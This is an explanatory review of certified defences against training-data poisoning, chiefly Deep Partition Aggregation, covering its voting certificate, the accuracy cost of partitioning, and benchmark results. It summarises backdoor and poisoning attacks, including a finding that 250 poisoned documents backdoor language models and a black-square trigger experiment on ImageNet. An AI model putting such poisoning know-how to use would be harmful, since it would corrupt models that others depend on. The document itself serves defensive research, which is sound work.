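# Accuracy loss from partitioning, and data-efficient base learners, in certified defences against data poisoning

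## How voting over partitions gives a guarantee, and why it costs accuracy

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A classifier learns from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as an image, with a label, and then assigns labels to new inputs. Someone who can add, delete or alter training examples can influence what it learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups such attacks largely by their aim. Some degrade a model's overall performance, some change its answers on a few chosen inputs, and some plant a backdoor, so that the model misclassifies any input carrying a trigger, such as a small patch on an image. Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, but around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to poison Gmail's spam filter.

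An attacker may need few poisoned examples, even against a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The absolute number of poisoned examples is therefore a sensible unit for a defence, and the defences described here use it.

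Many defences try to find the poisoned examples and remove them. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, note that such heuristics often fail once attackers adapt to them. A certified defence instead gives each test input a certificate, which is a number r such that provably no attack of size r or smaller, including one not yet invented, can change the prediction on that input. The prediction may still be wrong. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, contrast such certificates with older theoretical results, which bound average accuracy under assumptions about the data distribution and give no guarantee for any particular input.

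The measure of an attack's size depends on what the attacker may do. Under general poisoning, the attacker may insert and delete arbitrary training examples, and the size is the total number of insertions and deletions. Altering one example counts as two, because it means deleting the old version and inserting a new one. Under label flipping, the attacker may change only labels, and the size is the number of labels changed.

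*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that the defender does not need a clean training set to compute a certificate. Suppose the certificate on the data at hand is 9, and an attacker has made at most nine insertions or deletions. The clean data are then at most nine insertions or deletions away from the data at hand, so training on them would have led to the same prediction.

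### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

Levine and Feizi introduced their defence, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), in 2020, and its scheme of partitioning and voting is still standard. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it the state of the art for certified image classification under poisoning in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. Ghitu and Wicker have extended it to text generation, where the base models vote on each successive word or word fragment.

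The defender first chooses the number of partitions, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns a training example into an integer. The remainder after dividing that integer by k determines the example's partition. Levine and Feizi use the sum of an image's pixel values as the hash. The hash must depend on the example alone, so that inserting, deleting or reordering other examples cannot move it to a different partition. A rule such as "the first thousand examples go to partition one" would fail, because a single insertion at the top of the file would push one example across every boundary and change every partition.

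The certificate holds even if an attacker can tune pixel values to send poisoned examples to chosen partitions, because it already assumes the best placement for the attacker, with every poisoned example in a different partition. Some researchers have worried about this kind of targeting. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, regard the worry as a confusion caused by the use of a pixel-sum hash. They propose a sum with random weights, taken modulo a large prime, which is harder to manipulate.

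Next the defender runs the base learner, usually a neural network with its training procedure, separately on each partition to produce k base models. Training has to be deterministic, because the proof requires that an untouched partition produce exactly the same base model as before. Ordinary neural-network training depends on the order of the examples and on random numbers, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each partition and fix a different random seed for each one. Using different seeds makes the base models' outputs less correlated. The existing code they adapted normalised images with constants from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have slightly altered the input to every base model. They changed it to compute the constants within each partition.

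At test time each base model casts one vote and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller class index wins. The certificate for the test input is then

r = ⌊(a − b) / 2⌋

where a is the number of votes for the winning class and the brackets mean rounding down. To find b, take the votes of each other class, add 1 if that class has a smaller index than the winner, and keep the largest total. The added 1 is the tie-breaking term.

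Inserting or deleting a training example changes only one partition, so the base models trained on the other partitions, and their votes, stay the same. An attack that inserts or deletes r examples therefore changes at most r votes. In the worst case, each of these votes moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap between them by two, which is why the guarantee divides the gap by two.

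If k = 50 and the winning class gets 30 votes, the runner-up 12 and other classes the remaining 8, the gap is 18. Switching nine votes from the winner to the runner-up ties them at 21, and the tie goes to the class with the smaller index. If that is the winner, the prediction stands and the certificate is 9. If it is the runner-up, the nine changes overturn the prediction, and the formula gives (30 − 13)/2 = 8.5, which rounds down to 8. Ghitu and Wicker use a simpler condition that ignores the index and requires a gap of at least 2r + 1 votes, which gives r = 8 in both cases. Under general poisoning, a certificate of 9 covers only four altered examples, because each alteration can affect two partitions.

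The guarantee pessimistically assumes that one poisoned example in a partition is enough to change that base model's vote, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues state for label flipping. A certificate built on this assumption is called black-box, because the defender looks only at the votes and never inside the base models. In practice a base model may withstand several poisoned examples, as Wang and Feizi remark, so an ensemble can be much more robust than its certificate guarantees.

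### The ceiling, and what it costs to raise it

The certificate is largest when all k base models agree. In that case a = k and b is 0 or 1, so no certificate can exceed k/2. Fifty base models can therefore certify at most 25 insertions or deletions. A single model trained on all the data is DPA with k = 1, so it cannot certify even one.

If N training examples are split into k partitions of n = N/k examples each, DPA can certify against the insertion or deletion of at most 1/(2n) of the training set. With 1,000 examples per partition, that limit is 0.05%, however large the training set is. A larger training set split into partitions of the same size raises the maximum number of insertions or deletions DPA can certify against, but raising the maximum share requires smaller partitions.

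Gosch and colleagues name the size of the training set as the main obstacle to making k very large, and their experiments on graphs show how soon it can become a problem. Cora-ML is a data set of linked nodes in seven classes. With labels on 40% of the nodes, 281 partitions leave an average of four labels each, so a typical base model never sees an example of several of the classes. Even at k = 80, the ensemble's clean accuracy was only about 40%, against about 79% for one model trained without partitioning. Their remedy is to have the training procedure generate extra labels within each partition. Image data sets have many more labels, so accuracy declines at a larger k, but for the same reason. Learning curves tend to be steep at first and then flatten, so the first cuts in n reduce accuracy only a little and later cuts reduce it more.

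For ensembles that aim only at accuracy, Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation from the statistical literature to train each model on a random half of the data. That would be useless for certification, because any one poisoned example would be in the training data of half the models.

The ensemble's accuracy also depends on how often its base models make the same mistakes. Suppose 30% of the base models classify a test image correctly in a ten-class task. If the wrong votes are spread evenly, each wrong class gets about 8%, and the ensemble is right. If 40% of all votes go to a single wrong class, the ensemble is wrong, although the base models are as accurate as before. Voting can improve accuracy greatly when the errors are spread out. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, one of Levine and Feizi's ensembles reached 93% accuracy with base models that averaged about 50%.

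### When smaller partitions pay

What decides the certificate is the vote margin, the difference between the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, relate it to n. If the hash spreads examples evenly, each partition resembles a random sample of n examples. The share of votes for a class is then close to the probability that a base model trained on n random examples predicts that class. Write Δ(n) for the vote margin at that size. The gap in votes is about k × Δ(n), the certificate is half the gap, and k = N/n, so

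certificate ≈ N × Δ(n) / (2n).

In the example above the margin was 18/50 = 0.36. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000 the approximation gives 50,000 × 0.36 / 2,000 = 9, as before. (It leaves out the rounding and the tie-breaking term.)

Reducing n shrinks the denominator of this expression, which enlarges the certificate, but it usually also reduces the margin, which has the opposite effect. If the defender halves n, the certificate becomes N × Δ(n/2) / n, which is larger than the old value only if Δ(n/2) is more than half of Δ(n). For example, if the margin is 0.36 at n = 1,000, the break-even margin at n = 500 is 0.18. If the margin there is 0.25, the 100 base models give a gap of 25 votes and a certificate of 12. If it is 0.13, the certificate drops to 6, and the defender has trained twice as many models for a worse guarantee. Similarly, cutting n to a fifth enlarges the certificate if more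 than a fifth of the margin remains.

The following table applies the arithmetic to a training set of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, the size of the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

| Partitions k | Examples per base model n | Examples per class | Ceiling k/2 | Margin needed for a certificate of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 250 | 200 | 20 | 125 | 0.072 |
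| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 0.018 |

With 1,000 base models, a voting lead of under two percentage points gives the same certificate as a lead of 36 points with 50 models. But the correct class still has to get the most votes, and each of the 1,000 models has about five images of each class to learn from.

The break-even point also differs from one test input to the next. If an easy image's margin slips from 0.9 to 0.8 when k goes from 50 to 250, its certificate rises from about 22 to about 100. On a hard image, the margin might start at 0.3, and at k = 250 a wrong class might take the lead, in which case the image loses both its correct prediction and its certificate. A larger k therefore tends to give very large certificates on easy inputs but cause errors on hard ones, and the best k depends on the size of attack the defender worries about.

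The way to avoid this loss of accuracy is to use a more data-efficient base learner, which needs fewer clean examples to reach a given accuracy. If a new base learner achieves the same margin with n/2 examples as the old one did with n, the defender can double the number of partitions k and roughly double the certificate without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues conjecture that, up to a constant factor, no defence can do better than DPA with the most data-efficient learner.

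### How to measure the exchange

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly when the training data is not poisoned. Certified accuracy at r is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. The two are equal at r = 0, because every DPA prediction has a certificate of at least 0. Certified accuracy never rises as r grows, and it is zero beyond k/2.

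Certified accuracy at r is a lower bound on accuracy after any attack of size r. The bound is conservative for a whole test set because Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a different attack of size r for each test input, whereas a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them.

Papers often condense the curve into one number, the median certified robustness, which is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Suppose an ensemble classifies eight of ten test inputs correctly, with certificates of 20, 14, 11, 9, 6, 3, 2 and 0. Its clean accuracy is 80%, its certified accuracy at 10 is 30%, and its median certified robustness is 6. The median is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. An ensemble that is right on fewer than half of the inputs has no median, even if it has very large certificates on the inputs it gets right.

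### Bagging

Base models can also be trained on overlapping subsamples. In bagging, an older ensemble method, each base model trains on n examples drawn at random with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for this method. Training a model on every possible subsample is infeasible, so they trained 1,000 models and estimated the vote shares. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and they set the confidence at 99.9%. For attacks that alter existing examples, counting each alteration as one, the certificate is ⌈N × (1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/n)) − 1⌉, where Δ is a cautious estimate of the vote margin. For modest margins this is close to N × Δ / (2n), so the number of examples per base model plays the same role as in DPA. When Jia and colleagues increased n, clean accuracy rose, but certified accuracy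 fell faster as the attack grew, because a larger subsample is more likely to contain a poisoned example.

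## The first measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on three small-image benchmarks. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 39,209 photographs of road signs in 43 classes, or about 900 per class, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. Its images range from 15 to 250 pixels square. Levine and Feizi resized them to 48 pixels square for training but computed the hash from the original images, so that the certificates apply to the images as an attacker would supply them.

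The base learner on all three datasets was a Network-in-Network, a 2013 design for image classifiers that slides very small neural networks across an image instead of the linear filters used in an ordinary convolutional network. Levine and Feizi trained each base model from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the images in its own partition. They took the training settings from earlier work on self-supervised learning. To get more out of few images, they cropped them at random and, on CIFAR-10, also mirrored them. They switched off mirroring for MNIST, because the direction of a digit matters, and for GTSRB, because some road signs are mirror images of others. On a single GPU, the training times they report add up to about 75 minutes for the ensemble that was quickest to train (CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions) and 13.5 hours for the slowest (MNIST with 3,000).

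| Data set | Partitions k | Examples per base model n | Average base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness | Implied margin 2r/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | – |
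| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 0.80 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 0.08 |

The last column is the vote margin implied by each median, since a certificate is about half the gap in votes. (Rounding and tie-breaking can make the true margin slightly larger.)

The best medians differ greatly between the data sets. On MNIST, half of the test images withstand 509 insertions or deletions, which is 0.85% of the training set. The median is 9 (0.018%) on CIFAR-10 and 20 (0.05%) on GTSRB. GTSRB's median is more favourable relative to class size, at about 2% of an average class, compared with 0.2% on CIFAR-10.

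### Why more partitions helped only on MNIST

Going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions on MNIST multiplied k by 2.5, so the median image had to keep 1/2.5, or 40%, of its margin for its certificate not to shrink. It kept about 45%, and the median certificate rose by 14%. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions multiplied k by five, so the required share was 20%. Only 11% of the margin remained, and the median certificate fell from 9 to 5. On GTSRB, Levine and Feizi doubled k, so the required share was half. Only a tenth of the margin remained, and the median certificate fell from 20 to 4.

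With 1,000 partitions, CIFAR-10 has no median, because the ensemble classifies only 44.52% of the test images correctly even when nothing is poisoned.

Two or three values of k per data set are too few to locate the best one. On CIFAR-10 the highest median probably lies at 50 partitions or slightly more. A certificate of 10 would require a margin of 0.80 with 25 partitions, more than twice the margin observed with 50, but only 0.20 with 100 partitions.

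The loss was most abrupt on GTSRB. Halving the partitions, from about 18 images per class to nine, cut average base accuracy from 74% to 36%. On CIFAR-10, a fivefold cut in partition size lowered it by only 21 percentage points. One cause seems to be lighting, which varies widely among the road-sign photographs. Levine and Feizi repeated the GTSRB experiment with histogram equalisation, a standard operation that spreads out the brightness values within each image. At k = 50, average base accuracy rose from 73.94% to 80.98%, clean accuracy from 89.20% to 91.84%, and the median from 20 to 23, close to the ceiling of 25. The benefit was larger at k = 100. They suggest that a small partition is likely to lack examples of some classes in some lighting conditions, and that equalisation makes this matter less. Because the operation treats each image separately, it does not affect the proof.

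This is a small example of a more data-efficient base learner. It also shows that the losses in the table depend on the training procedure as well as the data. If a base learner kept the original GTSRB margin of 0.80 with 100 partitions, the median would be 40 instead of 4.

### How weak base models make an accurate ensemble

The MNIST ensemble with 3,000 partitions is 93% accurate, although each base model trains on only about 20 images. If the hash works like a random draw, the chance that a partition contains no example of a particular digit is about 0.9^20, or 12%. The average partition therefore lacks roughly one of the ten digits, and its base model cannot learn that digit. But different partitions lack different digits, and any given digit appears in most partitions.

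The correct digit also does not need a majority. At the average accuracy of 49.54%, it gets about 1,486 of the 3,000 votes, so a single wrong digit would need nearly all of the other 1,514 to beat it.

Levine and Feizi describe two extremes: with completely uncorrelated errors among the base models, the ensemble would be almost 100% accurate wherever base accuracy exceeded 50%, while with perfectly correlated errors it would be no more accurate than a base model. MNIST at k = 3,000 is close to the uncorrelated extreme. CIFAR-10 at k = 50 is much further from it. Its base models are more accurate than the MNIST ones (56% against 50%), but the ensemble reaches only 70%. On the remaining 30% of test images, a wrong class gets the most votes (or wins a tie), so many base models must be making the same mistake.

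Voting cancels errors that depend on which images a partition happened to receive (variance), but not errors that most models make when they have so few images to learn from (bias). Smaller partitions increase the bias, which limits how far voting can make up for their size on a harder task. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 partitions cut average base accuracy by 33 points and ensemble accuracy by 26.

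The choice of random seeds slightly affects how much the base models' errors overlap. A seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as where to crop each image. Levine and Feizi compared using one seed for all partitions with using a different seed for each. Different seeds raised clean accuracy by 0.02 to 0.92 percentage points in all seven configurations in the table. On MNIST at k = 3,000, average base accuracy was almost identical (49.52% with one seed and 49.54% with many), but clean accuracy rose from 92.90% to 93.36%. The base models were no better individually, so they must have agreed less often on wrong answers. Levine and Feizi suspect that repeating the same pattern of crops in thousands of tiny training sets gives all the models a common bias.

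Using different seeds barely changed the median certificate. It rose by 5 on MNIST at k = 1,200 and by 1 on GTSRB at k = 100, did not change in three configurations, and fell from 513 to 509 on MNIST at k = 3,000. CIFAR-10 at k = 1,000 had no median with or without different seeds. One possible reason for the fall is that similar models also agree more often when they are right, which widens the margin on images the ensemble classifies correctly.

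### The best k depends on the attack

A median is only one point on the curve of certified accuracy. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, retrained the DPA ensembles with the same settings and reported certified accuracy at several attack sizes. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, added further points. The results from both papers are combined below.

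| Attack size r | CIFAR-10, k = 50 | CIFAR-10, k = 250 | GTSRB, k = 50 | GTSRB, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 70.15% | 55.84% | 88.80% | 55.56% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% | 74.15% | 38.24% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% | 49.12% | 22.84% |
| 30 | 0% | 25.81% | 0% | 12.75% |

On CIFAR-10, with no poisoning, the ensemble with 50 partitions is 14 points more accurate than the one with 250. Its lead in certified accuracy shrinks to two points at an attack size of 10, and at 20 it is 15 points behind. The curves cross between 10 and 15. At 15, k = 50 certifies 33.46%, and k = 250 must certify at least 34.01%, the figure it still has at 20. So 50 partitions are better against ten or fewer poisoned images and 250 are better against 15 or more, although the median certified attack size is higher for 50 (9, against 5 for 250). The larger ensemble also certifies 9% of the test images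 against 60 insertions or deletions, whereas the smaller one cannot certify any beyond 25.

The two GTSRB curves cross at a much larger attack size. At 22, the ensemble with 50 partitions still certifies 37.73% of the images, while k = 100 can certify at most 22.84%, its certified accuracy at 20. The larger ensemble takes the lead only at 23 or 24, just below the largest attack size the smaller one can certify. By then it certifies fewer than a quarter of the images, so few defenders would give up 33 points of clean accuracy to use it.

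On MNIST, the choice between 1,200 and 3,000 partitions is closer. With 1,200 partitions, certified accuracy at an attack size of 50 is 94.12%, which is higher than the 93.36% that the ensemble with 3,000 partitions achieves with no attack. The extra partitions therefore lower certified accuracy for small attacks. At an attack size of 500, the smaller ensemble certifies 32.42% of the test images, while the larger one still certifies at least half. The smaller ensemble cannot certify any images against attacks larger than 600.

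These curves were also better than those for bagging. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reported certified accuracy below 40% at an attack size of 10 and below 25% at 20 for defences based on random subsamples, with a 0.1% chance of error. The better DPA ensemble at each attack size certified 46% and 34%, respectively, with no chance of error. The comparison is inexact because the bagging certificates cover a somewhat more general kind of attack.

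### From-scratch results since 2020

With the same base learner, the baseline's certified accuracy has hardly changed. In *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* (2025), Ooi trained Network-in-Network ensembles with Levine and Feizi's settings. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, certified accuracy at an attack size of 10 was 46.30%, against 46.44% in 2022. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, it was 32.44% at an attack size of 500, against 32.42%. The CIFAR-10 difference is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.2 points that Rezaei and colleagues found when they trained the 50-partition ensemble 16 times. On GTSRB with 50 partitions, Ooi's figure at an attack size of 20 was two points higher than the earlier one (51.16% against 49.12%), perhaps because Ooi evaluated on a fixed set of 10,000 test images.

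Much of the later work has enlarged the certificates without improving the base models, for example by letting partitions overlap or by holding a run-off vote between the two leading classes. Each of these adds at most about five points. In a partial exception, Rezaei and colleagues trained several networks on each partition with different seeds and averaged their scores before casting the partition's vote. Each partition still has one vote, so the guarantee is unchanged, but the vote depends less on chance in training. With 16 networks per partition, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at k = 50 rose from 46.44% to 50.94% at an attack size of 10, and from 19.36% to 25.97% at 20. This required 16 times as much training.

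Rezaei and colleagues also report a rise to 46.95% at an attack size of 20 with 32 networks per partition, but that figure is doubtful. With a run-off vote added, they report 27.47% for 16 networks and 47.61% for 32. Ooi repeated both run-off experiments and got 27.43% and 27.56%. On GTSRB, too, Rezaei and colleagues gained less than one point by going from 16 networks to 32. The benefit of averaging over seeds appears to level off once it has removed most of the training noise, since it adds no information about the images.

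Ooi's own improvement was to the certificate. Ooi used an optimisation program to bound the damage that one poisoned training set could do to a whole batch of test images, instead of allowing a separate attack on each image. With batches of 400, this raised the guaranteed accuracy of plain DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions from 46.30% to 54.34% at an attack size of 10. The base models and their votes did not change. The batch certificate guarantees how many predictions stay correct but not which ones, so it cannot replace a certificate for an individual image.

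Wang, Levine and Feizi tested stronger augmentation alongside their Lethal Dose Conjecture in 2022, and it improved base models trained from scratch. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, still call voting over partitions or random samples the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning, but more recent experiments often begin with a network already trained on other images or on the whole data set. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), the DPA base models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who study label flipping, reuse features that Levine and Feizi's networks had learned from the unlabelled training images. Neither set of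 results measures what a base model can learn from its own partition alone.

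## ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels: how many partitions a task allows

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB have at most 60,000 training images and 43 classes. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, about 25 times as many as CIFAR-10, so a defender using DPA can make more partitions without making them smaller. But ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, and learning to tell them apart takes many more examples. When Wang and Feizi tried DPA on ImageNet in 2023, splitting the data into only three partitions reduced accuracy by almost a third relative to a single model.

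The experiments used ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) had proposed this version in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* as a substitute that needs less computation than the original. It keeps all the images and classes, with 732 to 1,300 training images per class, but the loss of detail makes the task harder. The base learner trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for 20 epochs, or passes through its training data. The networks became narrower as k grew, to limit computation.

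In the table, top-1 accuracy is ordinary clean accuracy on 50,000 validation images. Top-100 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among 100 guesses.

| Partitions k | Examples per base model n | Largest possible certificate | Top-1, one base model | Top-1, ensemble | Top-100, one base model | Top-100, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 0 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
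| 3 | 427,056 | 1 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 90.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 320,292 | 2 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 85.71% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 183,024 | 3 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 81.20% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 142,352 | 4 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 77.33% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 80,073 | 8 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 72.27% | 83.17% |

### What sixteen partitions can guarantee

With 16 partitions, no certificate can exceed 8 poisoned images, or 0.0006% of the training set. Using that many partitions lowers accuracy by 34 percentage points from the original 52.5%.

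Wang and Feizi did not report certified accuracy, but the accuracy of the base models limits it. A correct prediction gets the maximum certificate of 8 only if all 16 base models vote for it. A model trained on a sixteenth of the data classifies 10.93% of the images correctly, so if that model is typical, certified accuracy at 8 is at most about 11%. With three partitions, a certificate of 1 also requires a unanimous vote, so the ensemble can guarantee at most about 33% accuracy against a single inserted image.

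They tested the ensembles against a backdoor attack. They put a black square, 16 pixels wide, in the centre of randomly chosen training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. Then they added the square to every validation image and counted how often the model chose the target class. With 32 poisoned training images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single model and 23% against the 16-partition ensemble. With 384, it succeeded more than 97% of the time against both. A trigger of one black pixel needed far more poisoned images to work. With 1,281, it succeeded 67% of the time against the single model and 0.35% against the 16-partition ensemble.

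The ensemble resisted attacks several times larger than any it could certify against. Wang and Feizi attribute this to "poisoning overfitting", in which an attack works less well when the training set shrinks, even if the percentage of poisoned examples stays the same. When there are only a few poisoned images, a network can memorise them without learning a trigger that works on new images. Each of the 16 partitions contains roughly the same percentage of poisoned images as the whole training set, but only about a sixteenth as many. If only the percentage mattered, partitioning would not have helped. However, the attack was simple, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find a trigger that a network learns from fewer examples.

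### Easier tasks from the same images

ImageNet's size and difficulty affect the result in opposite directions, so Wang and Feizi varied the difficulty while keeping the images and networks the same. They used top-m accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if any of the model's m guesses is right. In an ensemble, each base model votes for its m most likely classes. The model must pick the right class out of 1,000 when m = 1, but only has to narrow the choice to 100 classes when m = 100, which is closer to a coarse classification. They treat m = 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as seven tasks of decreasing difficulty.

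The ensemble kept more of the single model's accuracy on easier tasks. At k = 16 it kept 35% of the single model's top-1 accuracy, 50% of its top-5, 66% of its top-20 and 86% of its top-100. The drop in percentage points was less regular, at 34 for top-1, 39 for top-3 and 14 for top-100.

These figures make the easy tasks look somewhat better than they are. Random guessing would already give a top-100 accuracy of 10%. The 14-point drop in top-100 accuracy also means that the error rate rose more than fivefold, from 3% to 17%, whereas the top-1 error rate less than doubled, from 47% to 82%. A defender who needs 97% accuracy could not use even three partitions on the easiest of these tasks.

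### How much accuracy voting recovers

The table also shows how much accuracy each base model loses and how much voting recovers. A model trained on a sixteenth of the data has a top-1 accuracy of 10.93%, and a vote among 16 such models raises it to 18.29%. This recovers only 18% of the gap between the base model and a single model trained on all the data. For the other values of k, voting recovers between 15% and 28% of the gap. It does better on top-100 accuracy, where it recovers 44% at k = 16.

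Voting helped far more on MNIST. Wang and Feizi conclude that weak but diverse models can form an accurate ensemble in theory, but that in practice the base models need decent accuracy.

Part of the difference may come from the number of base models voting. The larger MNIST ensemble had 3,000. When only three or four models choose among 1,000 classes, each vote will often go to a different class, and the tie-breaking rule then determines the prediction. With 16 models, the correct class gets 1.7 votes on average, so a wrong class can win with two or three. More models would make these errors rarer, but only if each had as much data as before.

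The gain at k = 3 is only three points, compared with seven or eight elsewhere. The single model used for comparison may have been unusually accurate by chance. A single model's accuracy fell by nearly nine points when its training data was cut from a third of the full set to a quarter, but by less than six points with the much larger cut from a quarter to a seventh.

### Choosing k from single models

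If voting adds little, a defender can estimate an ensemble's accuracy by training just one of its base models. Wang and Feizi use this to estimate how many partitions a task allows. Their estimate, the data-to-complexity ratio, is the size of the training set divided by the sample complexity, which is the number of examples a learner needs to approach a target accuracy. (The Lethal Dose Conjecture gives the same ratio a theoretical role, as a limit on the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate.)

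To apply it, the defender chooses a target accuracy, trains single models on smaller and smaller random fractions of the data, and finds the smallest n that still reaches the target. The number of partitions is then

k ≈ N / n.

Suppose the target is a top-100 accuracy of 80%. A single model reaches 90.92% with a third of the data, 85.71% with a quarter, 81.20% with a seventh and 77.33% with a ninth. The smallest sufficient fraction is a seventh, so n is about 183,000 and k is 7. However, the ensemble reached 88.72% with seven partitions and still reached 83.17% with 16. Here the rule underestimates the usable number of partitions by a factor of more than two, and following it would limit certificates to 3 instead of 8. For a top-1 target of 50%, a third of the data is already far too little, and the rule correctly excludes three or more partitions.

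The ratio is therefore a sensible starting point, from which the defender can try somewhat larger ensembles. Training one pilot model on a sixteenth of the data took about 0.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for the full ensemble of 16.

The caution also helps certification. If base models that cast one vote each are right on a share p of the images, the correct class gets an average share p of the votes. Even if all the wrong votes go to a single class, the correct class leads by 2p − 1 on average. With p = 0.8, that lead is 0.6, enough for a certificate of about 0.3k. An ensemble that reaches 80% accuracy only through voting isn't assured of that lead, because it may classify many images correctly by only a narrow margin.

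DPA's proof assumes that k is fixed. If the defender chooses k by training on data that an attacker may have poisoned, the poisoned examples could change k, and with it every partition. The defender should instead train the pilot models on separate, trusted data, or choose k beforehand from experience with a similar task.

### Narrower networks and the cost of partitioned training

Partitioning does not in itself require more training. Over 20 epochs, k models trained on N/k examples each will process as many images in total as one model trained on N. Prediction does take more compute, because every base model must process every test image. If the networks stay the same size, a prediction with 16 partitions takes 16 times as much compute as one with a single model.

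Wang and Feizi argue that a model with less data does not need such a large network, and they propose square-root width scaling. The width of a convolutional network is the number of filters in its layers. Each filter takes as input the output of every filter in the previous layer, so computation grows with the square of the width. Dividing the width by √k divides the computation per image by about k, so k of these narrower networks together need about as much computation per image as the original. Each base model also trains on only N/k images, so in principle training all k models takes 1/k of the computation needed to train the original.

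The times are from one GPU. The single model had a width of 128, twice the standard for a ResNet-50. The inference times are for all 50,000 validation images, processed in batches of 128 or 512.

| Partitions k | Network width | Total training time | Inference, batches of 128 | Inference, batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 hours | 28.9 s | 26.6 s |
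| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 32.1 s | 29.9 s |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 hours | 47.2 s | 44.7 s |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 58.9 s | 56.0 s |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 119.4 s | 77.9 s |

The savings were much smaller than the ideal. At k = 16, training took a little over half as long as for the single model, whereas perfect scaling would have cut it to 20 minutes. Inference took eight times as long with the smaller batches and almost six times as long with the larger ones, instead of the same time. The first layer and the final layer, which has an output for each of the 1,000 classes, shrink only in proportion to the width, and they account for much of the computation in a narrow network. Tasks with fewer classes should come closer to the ideal.

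In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described the number of networks needed for very heavy partitioning as prohibitive. The timings suggest that total training time is not the main problem, at least up to 16 partitions. The computation needed for prediction, however, keeps growing with the number of partitions.

### How much of the drop comes from a lack of data

The base models had a sixteenth of the data, a quarter of the width and far less training than the single model, so all three differences may have contributed to the fall in accuracy from 52.53% to 18.29%. Each base model trained for twenty epochs on 80,073 images, or 1.6 million image presentations, compared with 25.6 million for the single model. With the same batch size, that means a sixteenth as many weight updates.

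Width probably explains only a small part of the accuracy loss, at least at k = 4. The base models at k = 4 had a width of 64, and a network of that width trained on all the data reached 50.72%, less than two points below the wider one. The base model, trained on a quarter of the data, was 28.5 points below. The effect of width at k = 16 is less clear because Wang and Feizi did not train a network of width 32 on the full data set.

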